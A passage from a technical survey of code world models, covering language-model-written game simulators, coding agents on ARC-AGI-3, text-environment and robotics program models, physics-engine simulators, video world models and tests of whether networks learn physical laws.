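Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are the best evidence that searching in a generated program leads to stronger play, because Gemini almost always made legal moves there and still lost. In backgammon and the small chess game, the program helped mainly by identifying legal moves. In bargaining, the agent scored 8.9 points to Gemini's 3.3 when it went first and 8.8 to 4.7 when it went second. If the printed inference function is typical, playing the bargaining game well doesn't require realistic guesses about the opponent.

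A second opponent used the same kind of search with the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues write that neither agent clearly won in any of the games without hidden information, but in their detailed results the agent with the generated program lost 185 of 200 backgammon games. The program got about one in 1,500 transitions wrong. Each decision could involve up to 10,000 random games played to the end, so these errors may have affected many of the estimates.

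The team generated five programs for each game. Murphy notes that some inference functions failed outright, for example by leaving the cards unshuffled. For games with hidden information, the researchers removed bad programs by having the resulting agents play each other and rejecting any that scored far below the best. One of the generated programs served as the referee, so a rule that all five programs got wrong would go unnoticed.

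The forfeits led some of the team to a simpler idea, AutoHarness, which co-author Carter Wendelken describes in a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026). The language model still picks the moves, but generated code checks whether each one is legal, and the model has to suggest another if it isn't. Murphy reports that the checks made every move legal in tests on 145 text games. With these checks, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games. Writing a legality checker is much easier than writing a full simulator, but a planner can't use it to search ahead.

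### Why gin rummy was too hard

Gin rummy was the only game whose programs were still failing a large share of the transition tests when the calls ran out:

| Open deck, tests from new games | Transition accuracy | Inference accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.98 | 1.00 | 23 |
| Leduc poker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Quadranto | 1.00 | 0.99 | 6 |
| Hand of War | 0.98 | 0.94 | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 0.75 | 0.54 | 500 |

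Transition accuracy for gin rummy was 0.78 on the training recordings, although the paper's running text gives 0.84 for training and 0.79 for new games. With a closed deck, inference accuracy fell to 0.06 in training and 0.10 on new games, again after 500 calls.

Lehrach and colleagues suspect that gin rummy is hard to program because its scoring has several stages. Players collect melds, which are sets of the same rank or runs in one suit. Cards outside a meld are deadwood and count against the player. A player with at most 10 points of deadwood can knock, which ends the round. Suppose five cards of a hand form a run and the other five are the fours of hearts, clubs and diamonds and the five and six of hearts. The three fours make a set, which leaves 5 + 6 = 11 points, too many to knock. But the four, five and six of hearts make a run, which leaves 4 + 4 = 8. A program that looks for sets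 first would show the player the wrong deadwood total and forbid a legal knock.

The scoring after a knock depends on all of this. The opponent can add cards to the knocker's melds, such as the seven of hearts to the run above. If the opponent then has more deadwood than the knocker, the knocker scores the difference. If the opponent ends up with 6 points of deadwood against the knocker's 8, the opponent scores the difference of 2 plus a bonus of 25. A player who knocks with no deadwood gets a bonus, and the opponent can't add any cards. A mistake at any stage makes the final reward wrong, and the failed test shows only the wrong total, not which stage caused it. Five random games also provide few examples of this scoring, since players who discard at random rarely get their deadwood low enough to knock.

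The inference function is also hard to get right, because it must produce a deal and draws in which the opponent holds each card when discarding it. In a simpler version, the function infers only the current state, and the test checks only the latest observation. Inference accuracy rose to 0.95 with this version, but the inferred state can contradict earlier turns.

The gin rummy agent beat Gemini by about 120 points a game but lost to a player that picked legal moves at random, by 5 points when it went first and 16 when it went second. Forfeits account for both results. A player lost 123 points for forfeiting, and every average score in the study's gin rummy matches equals 123 times the difference between the two players' forfeit rates. For example, the agent forfeited 13% of its games as second player against the random opponent, and its average loss was 15.99 points, which is 0.13 × 123.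 The games without a forfeit averaged zero points, probably because the cards ran out before anyone knocked. With a closed deck, the agent forfeited at least 97% of its games against the random player. It also lost to Gemini when it went second, although the paper reports that the closed-deck agent beat or matched Gemini.

In April 2026, Murphy still described gin rummy as "just too hard". *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* later tested weaker models on the game and gave them no chance to repair their programs. GPT-4o wrote 25 gin rummy programs. All had the required functions, but they passed none of the tests of the game's rules and only 5% of the tests involving hidden information. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained to write such programs, scored 0% and 9%. It sometimes added a comment that guessing the history was too difficult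 and returned something simpler, such as the last move. Neither result shows what the models of late 2026 could do. In the talk published by Snorkel AI, Wendelken says that each step up in model size produced noticeably better world models, so larger models may eventually manage gin rummy.

### Mind-Studio and the value of accurate lookahead

Video games hide information in another way. In Montezuma's Revenge, the same picture can occur under different hidden conditions, such as exactly where a ladder can be entered. In *Mind-Studio*, from June 2026, the language model writes these conditions into one program as ordinary rules, with an order of priority for when several apply, rather than using an inference function to guess them.

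The system first chooses which recorded steps to show the language model, since most of them are just ordinary movement. Each step gets a score:

- 10 points for each object that appears or disappears
- 1 + 0.3·|dx| + 0.5·|dy| points for an object that moves dx pixels sideways and dy pixels up or down
- 4 points for each relation between objects that starts or stops, such as touching a rope
- 10 points if the step includes a game event

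A step in which the player walks two pixels scores 1.6. If the player also picks up the key, the step scores at least 21.6, because the key disappears and an event occurs. The paper calls this selection by entropy, but the score is a weighted count whose weights the researchers set by hand.

The prompt lists the fixed parts of the game once and then only what changes at each step, which fits 279 steps into the space of 17 complete ones. When the prompt used the 17 complete steps instead, the single-step accuracy of the Montezuma program written by Qwen3-Coder, the study's main model, fell from 46% to 8%. Those 17 steps were consecutive rather than selected, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing good examples from that of having more of them.

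Repair matters much less here than in the DeepMind study. The system can give the language model up to 20 wrong predictions and prompt it for a patch, for up to three rounds. The gains were inconsistent, so the planning experiments used unrepaired programs. The researchers generated several candidates and kept the one that best predicted held-out recordings.

They then tested lookahead, which is closer to how a planner uses a program. Starting from the same saved moment, they held one action for 8 frames, or 16 in Skiing, in both the generated program and the real game. They counted the prediction as correct only if the player ended up at exactly the same pixel. In Montezuma's Revenge, the generated program was right for 48.7% of the actions the planner chose, against 0.3% for PoE-World's program. It was right 99% of the time when the player stood still, about half the time when the player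 walked, and never when the player jumped. In the shooting game Assault, the generated program was right for 95% of chosen actions, against 68% for PoE-World's.

Better lookahead hardly improved play. The planner was a language model that was given the predicted result of each action and could return to its last checkpoint after a failure. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached five of eight subgoals with Mind-Studio's program, PoE-World's program, or a language model's direct predictions. It did no better when it looked ahead in the real game. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the planner, it reached all eight subgoals with every source of predictions, including direct predictions that were never right for the actions it chose.

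PoE-World's own planner was too slow to include, so these results compare only the predictions. Across four games and five planners, the researchers made 56 comparisons between sources of different accuracy. The more accurate source did at least as well in 44 of them (better in 16 and tied in 28) and worse in 12.

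## Coding agents in unfamiliar environments: does an executable model help?

In the systems described so far, researchers decided in advance that a language model would write a simulator. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, can decide for themselves whether to build a simulator, keep notes in plain English, or write a short script and throw it away. Several studies from 2026 examine whether these agents do better when they are required to maintain an executable model. The most direct evidence comes from a set of games called ARC-AGI-3.

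### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player has to discover what these actions do and how to win without instructions. Nothing moves between turns. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The foundation made 25 games public and kept 110 private, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation included only games that at least two of them finished.

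The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If people need h actions for a level and the agent takes a, the official scoring program, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it, awards

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here h is the upper median among the people who completed the level, for example the third best of five. (The foundation's report prints the square outside the brackets, which would allow a score of 1.32, but its text also gives 115% as the maximum.) An agent that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes only the first three of six levels, at human pace, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%.

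Only moves in the real game count, not thinking or running code, so an agent with an accurate simulator could test a thousand plans there and play only one in the real game.

Scores rose quickly. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the games reserved for testing commercial models. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%, but Grok 4.7, from September, scored only 10%.

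Some of this rise is due to the harness, the software that sends a model its prompts and manages its memory. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports results for GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, neither of which requires a simulator. The best score was 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns.

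### Four versions of one agent

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, took apart an earlier agent that combined all three of the things in the title. The study compares four versions, each of which adds one requirement to the version before it:

- The text version describes the game's rules in a file.
- The executable version also maintains a simulator and planning code, organised however it likes.
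- The simplification version also receives regular prompts to make its model simpler and more general.
- The verification version also has to fill in a fixed set of functions, and gets programs that test them against everything it has seen.

In the last version, a test program replays every recorded attempt in the simulator, draws the frame the simulator predicts after each action, and compares all 4,096 cells with the real frame. Another checks that the agent's planner can solve every level the agent has already completed.

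All four versions ran in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex (distinct from the older Codex model that translated sentences into Church), with the same access to files, a command line and Python. Rodionov tested them with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at high and xhigh reasoning effort. Each combination of version, model and effort level played each of the 25 public games once, for 400 playthroughs. The agent started every game with an empty workspace, and a playthrough ended if the agent used 1,500 actions on one level.

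### A table and a rule

The simplification prompts deal with a problem that replay can't detect. Suppose a player walks right along a corridor with a wall at square 3. The player moves from square 0 to 1, then from 1 to 2, and then stays at 2. Both of these programs reproduce the recording:

```python
seen = {(0, "right"): 1, (1, "right"): 2, (2, "right"): 2}

def step_table(x, action, walls):
    return seen.get((x, action), x)

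def step_rule(x, action, walls):
    new = x + 1 if action == "right" else x - 1
    return x if new in walls else new
```

In a new room, the wall is at square 5 and the player presses right at square 2. The table predicts that the player stays at 2, and the two-line rule predicts a move to 3. The table has overfitted, which means it records individual cases but not what causes them.

One standard reason to prefer the rule is the principle of minimum description length, which selects the program that minimises

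length of the program + length of the data once the program is known

The second term is zero for both programs because both reproduce the recording without correction. The table is about as short as the rule after three observations, but after a hundred different ones the table is far longer and the rule hasn't changed.

Rodionov's agent relies on prompts instead of calculating any such length. A small program that manages the game sends them whenever the agent hands back control, normally after finishing or failing a level. The prompts tell the agent to remove distinctions the evidence doesn't require and to replace special cases with shared rules. The agent gets one short prompt on the first level and later gets four in a row, the last about the planner. The verification version is also told not to load recorded observations into the simulator. It may patch a frame it can't explain, but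 the checker then prints a warning that some rule is probably missing.

A simple rule can still be wrong. The two-line program above also predicts what happens when the player presses left, even though nobody has tried it. Repeated rewriting can also make a partly correct model worse.

### What each addition was worth

The scores are out of 100, averaged over the 25 games. The costs are token counts weighted by price, so an output token counts as one and an input token counts for much less.

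| Model and effort | Text | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| Average cost (millions) | 78 | 74 | 151 | 195 |

Averaged over the four rows, requiring an executable model lowered the score by 1.8 points. Simplification then raised it by 4.0 points, and the verification package added another 4.5. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 had a much larger effect, adding about 24 points at either level of effort.

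Differences of a few points within a row mean little, because each agent played each game only once. In the last row, the verification version scored higher than the text version in ten games, lower in ten and the same in five. In one game, r11l, the verification version finished only the first of six levels and scored 4.8, while the text version scored 90.6. That game alone moved the average by 3.4 points, more than the gap between the two versions. Rodionov attributes the failure to tunnel vision in that playthrough, since the same version scored 85.9 or more on r11l in two of the other three settings.

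The consistency of the result is more convincing than its size. The verification version came first in every row, which would happen about once in 256 times if all four versions were equally good. But it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the text version. With GPT-5.5, the text version at xhigh effort scored higher with fewer tokens (72.5 with 68 million) than the verification version did at high effort (65.6 with 205 million).

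Rodionov then tried GPT-5.6 Sol with updated text and verification versions. At xhigh effort, the text version scored 92.3 and left five of the 183 levels unsolved, while the verification version scored 99.0 and solved them all. At maximum effort, both solved every level, with the text version scoring 96.0 and the verification version 98.8. The text version took 10,111 actions and the verification version 7,758, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. Verification still cost about three times as much. Rodionov concludes that this model, at this effort, doesn't need any of the three requirements to solve the public games efficiently.

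That conclusion may not extend to other games. The public games are easier than the rest, and they came out before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so either model may have been trained on them. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and blocked web search, but a model could still recognise a game from how it looks. On ARC Prize's official leaderboard, GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8%, using a much simpler harness on games it hadn't seen.

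### Would the agent write a simulator anyway?

Rodionov's comparison isolates the requirement to keep a simulator as a lasting file, not the use of code in general. The text version could also write a search script at any time and reuse it later in the same conversation, but the study doesn't count how often it did. If it regularly built small simulators, the table would understate the value of executable models.

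There is some evidence that strong agents build executable models of unfamiliar environments. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code, the model wrote parsers, game models and planners for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a navigation program, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened, which is a basic form of replay verification. When the model could not run code, it wrote notes in its own compact notation, with coordinates, rotations and ordered steps. These observations cover only one model, and ARC Prize does not report how often it built such tools.

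The study also didn't test text with simplification prompts, or verification without them. The last step added fixed functions, templates and test programs together, so we can't tell how much of the 4.5 points came from replay itself. And the controlling program never forced the agent to run the tests.

### When the harness enforces the check

In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit from executable models. Their harness also has the agent write a program and replay the full history in it, but it checks every action during play as well. The program predicts the next frame, the harness takes the action in the real game, and if the actual frame differs from the prediction, the harness cancels the rest of the plan. Rodionov's workspace contained a similar tool, but the prompts never mentioned it.

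With Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions, Zeng and colleagues removed one part at a time:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9 |
| No replay of the history | 62.3 |
| No planning tools | 59.2 |
| Prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No check during play | 52.4 |

An agent using a program without the check during play did worse than one using prose. The game LS20 shows how this can happen. The player has to reach a goal before running out of energy, and each refuelling station works only once. Without the check, the agent assumed stations were reusable. It took 42 more actions after its program's first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Over the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a prediction had failed within the same plan.

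An agent with an accurate program also needs search. On a later level of LS20, the version without planning tools started with a program that passed all 252 replay checks, but the agent worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions. The full system took 65.

The 14-point gap between program and prose is the best evidence that executability itself helps, but it probably includes other effects. A harness can't replay or search a page of English, so removing the program also removes most of what the other tools work on. Zeng and colleagues also compare their system with ordinary coding agents, but that baseline is weak. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 62.3 on the 25 public games in their tests, and their system raised this to 96.7. Rodionov's text version scored 96.0 with the same model, effort and games. The two studies differ in their prompts and limits, so the comparison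 isn't controlled, but it suggests that much of the improvement over plain Codex is possible without requiring a simulator.

Programs may have a clearer advantage in long tasks, where the history no longer fits into the language model's context. MazeBench is a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms and 100 gems. After about 20,000 actions in Zeng and colleagues' harness, GPT-6 Astra had written a 2,012-line program, while a version that kept prose notes instead had 6,133 lines of them. At a similar point, the agent with the program had collected 30 gems, compared with 23 for the same model in Codex. The agent with the program had learned early on that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it applied that rule to a new ice maze, found a 38-action route and followed it without a wrong prediction. By then the harness had condensed the conversation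 at least 20 times, so a rule kept only in the conversation could easily have been lost.

### Environments made of text

ARC-AGI-3 suits exact replay because its games are deterministic and every frame is a grid of symbols. Many agents work with text instead, where the same fact can appear in different words. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested executable models in seven text environments, including mazes, Wordle, online shopping and household tasks. A language model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, writes one Python program for each environment from recorded play. The program keeps a belief about the environment's hidden state, such as the set of words still possible in Wordle. After each action, it updates this belief, predicts the text the environment will return, and corrects the belief when the real text arrives.

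PatchWorld guards against memorised cases by testing repairs on separate data. It uses 60% of the recordings as examples for the program, 20% to decide whether to accept a repair, and 20% for the final test. A repair that only memorises its examples doesn't improve results on the second set. The prompt also includes both successes and failures for each type of action, so that the program has to account for when an action doesn't work.

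Bai and colleagues then deliberately added a lookup table, leaving the program's rules unchanged. The table stores the exact text that followed each pair of observation and action in the first set, whenever that pair always had the same outcome. It raised the predicted text's word overlap with the real text from 0.57 to 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1. But when an agent used the predictions to choose its next action, the table lowered the agent's success rate from 76.4% to 72.9%.

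The drop is weak evidence of a trade-off between predicting text and guiding decisions. Every maze result in the study is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that the test had only six mazes. One maze would then be worth 2.4 points of the average over the seven environments, and the two versions differ by exactly one maze. Word2World, a language model trained on the same recordings, provides better evidence. It had the highest word overlap, 0.85, but the agent using it succeeded in only 63.5% of tasks. In the shopping environment, that agent succeeded in 22.6% of tasks, compared with 58.5% for an agent using the plain program.

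The same mazes affect the comparison with an agent that doesn't look ahead. That agent succeeded in 74.4% of tasks, two points fewer than with the plain program, but without the mazes it did slightly better than the program, at 72.9% against 72.4%. In the household tasks, looking ahead with the program cut success from 17.5% to 6.0%. The program's more certain benefit is that it saves tokens. Predictions from a language model led to about the same success, 75.7%, but used about 64,000 tokens per task, while the program used none once it was written.

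In *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026), the agent reads code during play as a strict form of notes, but doesn't run it. GPT-4.1-mini writes this code after each task, as Python classes for the objects it encountered, plus short files on how to use them. In a crafting game, for example, it wrote a class for pink terracotta that lists which ingredient goes in which slot.

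On PlanCraft, the crafting benchmark, the agent solved 49.6% of 117 tasks, compared with 41.0% for the same model without a memory. On AlfWorld, the simulated household from the WorldCoder tests, it solved 41.7%, while ExpeL, a method that stores lessons in plain English, solved 60.1%. The researchers suggest that code helps most when tasks depend on exact mechanisms such as recipes, and that ordinary written advice may be enough for household routines.

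The system accepts new code only if every file still runs with the updated classes. Without this check, success on PlanCraft fell to 39.3%, slightly below the agent with no memory. Notes in plain English can't be tested this way, because a note that contradicts an older one doesn't produce an error. But the check doesn't verify that the code is accurate, so a class with the wrong recipe passes as long as the files that use it run.

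## Programs and neural predictors in physical worlds

The games and text environments above mostly supply their state as symbols and change in steps that a short rule can describe. A robot arm moves through a continuous range of positions, its motion changes abruptly when it touches something, and a camera records pixels rather than named objects. The programs that language models wrote for simulated bodies in 2024 were mostly poor, partly because they could not use a physics engine. Newer systems restrict the form of the program, use an existing engine for the physics, or leave part of the world to a neural network.

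### Choosing a law before fitting its constants

In a task called Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, adapted six earlier systems to tasks like this one. Two of them, PatchWorld and WorldCoder, produced programs that move the fingertip like a free particle:

```python
finger.x += dx
finger.y += dy
```

But actions in Reacher turn the joints. Suppose the arm is straight, two units long, and pointing right. Turning the shoulder by 0.1 radians moves the fingertip about 0.2 units up. If the arm points up, the same turn moves the fingertip about 0.2 units left. No rescaling of `dx` and `dy` can make the two lines above fit both cases, so changing the constants won't fix the program.

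VisualPatchWorld chooses the form of the law before it fits any numbers. Researchers first write a short list of candidate forms for each task. In PushT, a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into place, and the list comes from three yes-or-no choices: whether the pusher lags behind its commands, whether the block keeps sliding after a push, and whether it moves only on contact. This gives eight candidates. The system runs short experiments in the task's simulator and keeps the candidate that predicts the most results correctly. For Reacher, it arrives at a program that amounts to this:

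```python
q = q + B @ [1, dx, dy]           # turn the joints
finger = forward_kinematics(q)    # work out where the fingertip is
```

The system then fits constants such as `B` to recorded trajectories. It minimises

L(θ) = Σ over recordings Σₜ ‖ĝₜ(θ) − gₜ‖²

where gₜ is the recorded state at step t and ĝₜ is the program's prediction, computed from its own previous prediction instead of from the recording. Suppose a program places an object 0.1 units too far to the right at every step. Over twelve steps, the squared errors add up to only 0.12 if the program restarts from the recorded position each time, but to 6.5 if it continues from its own predictions. The second sum penalises the steady drift that ruins a long plan.

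The system produces ordinary Python by filling in templates that people supplied, and no language model writes the code. It therefore tests what a program can do once it has a suitable form, not whether a language model can find that form.

To choose actions, the planner uses the cross-entropy method. In Reacher, it samples 300 sequences of actions, simulates them all, keeps those that end nearest the goal and draws the next 300 from around them. After ten rounds, or 3,000 simulated plans, the robot carries out the start of the best plan, observes the result and plans again. Bai and Xiong tested 50 starting positions for each task, so one trial is worth two percentage points:

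| Task | Program | True physics engine | Program, with engine checking the best plans | Engine runs per decision when checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-room (steer to a target) | 96% | 100% | 100% | 900 of 3,000 |
| Reacher (reach with an arm) | 72% | 100% | 100% | 900 of 3,000 |
| PushT (push a block) | 22% | 96% | 96% | 2,700 of 9,000 |
| Cube (grasp and move a cube) | 86% | 94% | 84% | 120 of about 800 |

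The true engine scores high partly because Bai and Xiong chose planner settings with which it would succeed at least 90% of the time. When they had the Reacher planner commit to five steps at a time, the engine succeeded in only 16% of trials and the program in 8%.

The best of the six adapted systems reached 30% in Reacher and 2% in PushT. These systems had to find the form of the law themselves, and the adaptations left out some of the original systems' strengths, such as WorldCoder's exploration and PoE-World's planner. The gap is good evidence that the form of the law matters, but weaker evidence about how well language models write physics. In Two-room, where a simple law is enough, two of the adapted systems scored 98%.

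The Two-room program succeeds in 96% of trials although it has no rules for walls. One figure in the paper describes rules for walls and doors, but according to an appendix, the fitted program contains neither, and its predicted paths run straight through walls. A robot that replans every few steps can still reach many targets with such a program, particularly nearby ones. A planner for a larger building would need the wall rules, and readers cannot tell from the success rate that they are missing.

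### Why pushing is harder than reaching

The PushT program's predictions are off by about one pixel per step on average, but the robot succeeds in only 22% of trials. Like GIF-MCTS's accuracy score, this average gives little weight to rare but decisive steps, in this case those with contact. In one episode with contact that Bai and Xiong examined, the block moved 140.4 pixels in total, but the program predicted 16.2.

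Small errors also matter more near a surface. Suppose the block's edge is at position 10 and a plan takes the pusher to 10.5, which moves the block by 0.5. If the program places the pusher 0.6 too far back, it predicts no contact, so the plan looks no better than leaving the block alone, and the planner may discard it.

Checking the best 30% of plans in the true engine raises success from 22% to 96%. This cuts the number of engine runs by 70%, but each decision still takes 2,700 runs, so the planner relies heavily on the engine. The main comparison doesn't include a planner with 2,700 engine runs and no program, so it doesn't show how much the program contributes. The check also wouldn't be possible in an unfamiliar environment, where there would be no engine to run.

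### What the neural scores can be compared with

The programs above read exact positions from the simulator. When Bai and Xiong took positions from camera images instead, success stayed at 96% in Two-room and 22% in PushT but fell from 72% to 60% in Reacher and from 86% to 66% in Cube. They used software that finds objects by colour and shape, with a separate version for each task. A general vision-language model usually named the objects correctly, but its PushT coordinates had a root-mean-square error of 236 pixels, making them too inaccurate for planning a push.

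The paper also lists neural predictors that learn from images. One of them, LeWM, scored 87% in Two-room, 86% in Reacher, 96% in PushT and 74% in Cube. These figures come from separate work and indicate how hard the tasks are, but they aren't directly comparable with the programs' scores, because the networks learned from images, the programs learned from exact simulator states, and the planners differed. The PushT score does show that a network can learn enough from pixels about pushing to solve the task, without anyone writing down a law of contact.

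### Letting an engine do the physics

A language model can avoid writing laws of contact by calling a physics engine that already has them. The engine computes forces, collisions and friction, and the generated program only has to describe the objects and their initial states. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this with Chrono, an open-source engine. Their paper, *ChronoAgentic*, was first posted in May as "Coding Agent Is Good As World Simulator".

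The system divides the work among four agents, which can all use the same language model:

- A planning agent turns the request into a written plan that the user can correct. For "a laptop on a table", it records that the table supports the laptop, and ordinary code later computes the height from the dimensions of both.
- A coding agent writes the simulation, with access to tested examples and Chrono's source code. An automatic checker looks for about thirty kinds of known mistakes before the program runs.
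- A visual agent describes the rendered video.
- A reviewing agent compares that description with the plan and the recorded motion. Another program scans the motion for signs of trouble, such as objects that jump across the scene in one step, slowly sink or never come to rest.

If the reviewing agent finds a fault, the coding agent makes one targeted change and the system reruns the simulation. The system first runs the physics without rendering images, then renders a single frame from each camera, and then records the full video. This order saves time when an early stage fails. Repairs don't always bring the program closer to being correct, since fixing one fault can introduce another.

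Wang and colleagues compared the simulations with clips from ten video models, including Sora, Pika and Kling, on 80 scenarios from *PhyWorldBench*, a benchmark of physical realism in videos generated from text. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score each video on yes-or-no questions about whether the right objects appeared, whether the required event happened and whether the motion looked physically correct. The simulations passed every question in 82.5% of scenarios. Pika, the strongest video model, did so in 52.5%, and the average for the ten video models was 29.0%.

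The comparison favours the simulations in several ways. The scenarios come only from the eight categories the engine can handle, which exclude human and animal motion. The system could repair each simulation until its own reviewer accepted it, whereas each video model had one published clip. The judge also belongs to the same model family as the system's visual agent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap and the short length of some clips could each account for part of the gap. The video models are also old by late-2026 standards.

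More fundamentally, the judge assessed only how the videos looked. It couldn't measure forces or friction coefficients, so a block that slid twice as far as a real one could pass if the motion looked plausible. The judge also wrongly rejected simulations. It rejected one twig for bending, although the simulation built the twig from rigid pieces that can't bend, joined by breakable connections.

The engine and its renderer limit what the system can build, and repair can't add an effect that the engine doesn't support. All ten scenarios about energy conservation passed, but only five of the ten about fluids and particles did. Snow, paint and lava appeared as collections of spheres. In another failure, a cork bobbed because the program applied a formula for buoyancy, but the water was a solid transparent block that couldn't respond.

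The system's output is easy to inspect. A user can look up an object's mass in the program, change it and rerun the scene, and can check the recorded positions against known equations. The contact calculations are in the engine, where people can read and test them once for all the programs that call it.

### From a recording to a program

ChronoAgentic starts from a description, so it can set a mass or a starting speed freely. Rebuilding a scene from a recording is harder because the program has to match what happened. In *VisPhyWorld* (2026), a language model receives key frames from a video, such as one of a ball hitting a stack of blocks, and writes code to reproduce the scene. The benchmark then compares the video this code produces with the original.

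A program could also match the original by memorising each object's recorded path. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents rebuild scenes from videos of robots, prevents this. After the agent sets the initial state, objects may move only through the simulator's physics.

### Worlds made of video

Interactive video models don't need a list of objects. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind previewed in August 2025, generates a world from a text prompt and lets the user move through it. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that it runs at 24 frames per second in 720p. Each new frame draws on up to a minute of earlier frames, and a world stays consistent for several minutes. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, one of the company's researchers explains that Genie 3 doesn't use a game engine. The network itself generates the reflections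 on a floor, the spread of spilled water and the rolling of a ball when the user bumps into it. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced in January that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan in the United States could try it.

A programmer would need a detailed scene, a fluid simulator and a good renderer to get the same effects from code. This breadth is the main strength of video models, and newer ones are also easier to control. LingBot-World 2.0, from July 2026, adds agents that let a user change events while the world is running.

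Keeping track of past events is harder for a video model than for a program. According to the survey in *Code World Model*, video models typically train on clips shorter than a minute. If a user locks a door and comes back ten minutes later, a program's `locked` variable still has the same value. A video model has to preserve that fact in stored frames or some other form of memory, where the user can't look it up.

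The clearest measurements of physical errors are for models that generate fixed clips. On Wang and colleagues' 80 scenarios, the ten video models met all the physical criteria in 19% to 55% of cases. These results may be weak evidence about the interactive systems of late 2026, which are newer and also have to respond to a user. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen et al., 2026) introduced CrashTwin, which measures how world models fail when several agents move at once.

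### Good orbits without Newton's law

A network can also make excellent predictions without learning the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

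Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. To see what law they implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same search recovered the correct law when a model received the true masses, positions and velocities.

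The force test has a weakness, though, because the network may have had no way to work out the planet's mass, which is part of the force formula. A planet's acceleration, G · m₂ / r², doesn't depend on its own mass, so its orbit is almost the same whatever that mass is. The simulations also left out the pull between planets, so only the sun's slight wobble could reveal how heavy a planet is. For a planet like Jupiter, that wobble is about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which is smaller than the steps of about 0.014 in the network's coordinates. The missing mass doesn't explain the whole failure, because three of the five formulas also leave out the distance, which the network did have.

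The researchers' other tests, which are based on inductive bias, don't have this problem. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow several. In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on a few examples, and measured whether it gave the same label to sequences that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer already trained on 20 million games scored 0.70, and one with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71.

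The trained networks nevertheless predicted legal moves about 90% of the time or better. When the researchers had them reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seem to have learned as much about the board as their task required. That may be enough for a planner that needs only the legal moves, but not for working out which player has more pieces along the edge.

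Built-in structure can also help a neural network learn a physical law. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravitation after the researchers built his laws of motion into its design. A program isn't automatically better than a network. Code that draws an ellipse for each planet could predict orbits very well without containing a law of force, though someone reading the code could see that the law was missing.

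*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment comparing the two approaches on equal information. A language model and a small neural network both learned from 1,000 recorded steps of a simulated software project, with no description of its rules. The language model's programs got 43% of the test steps right, both at the original scale and when the quantities were ten times larger. The network's accuracy fell from 40% to 0% at the larger scale. When the language model was given the rules in writing, its program was right every time.

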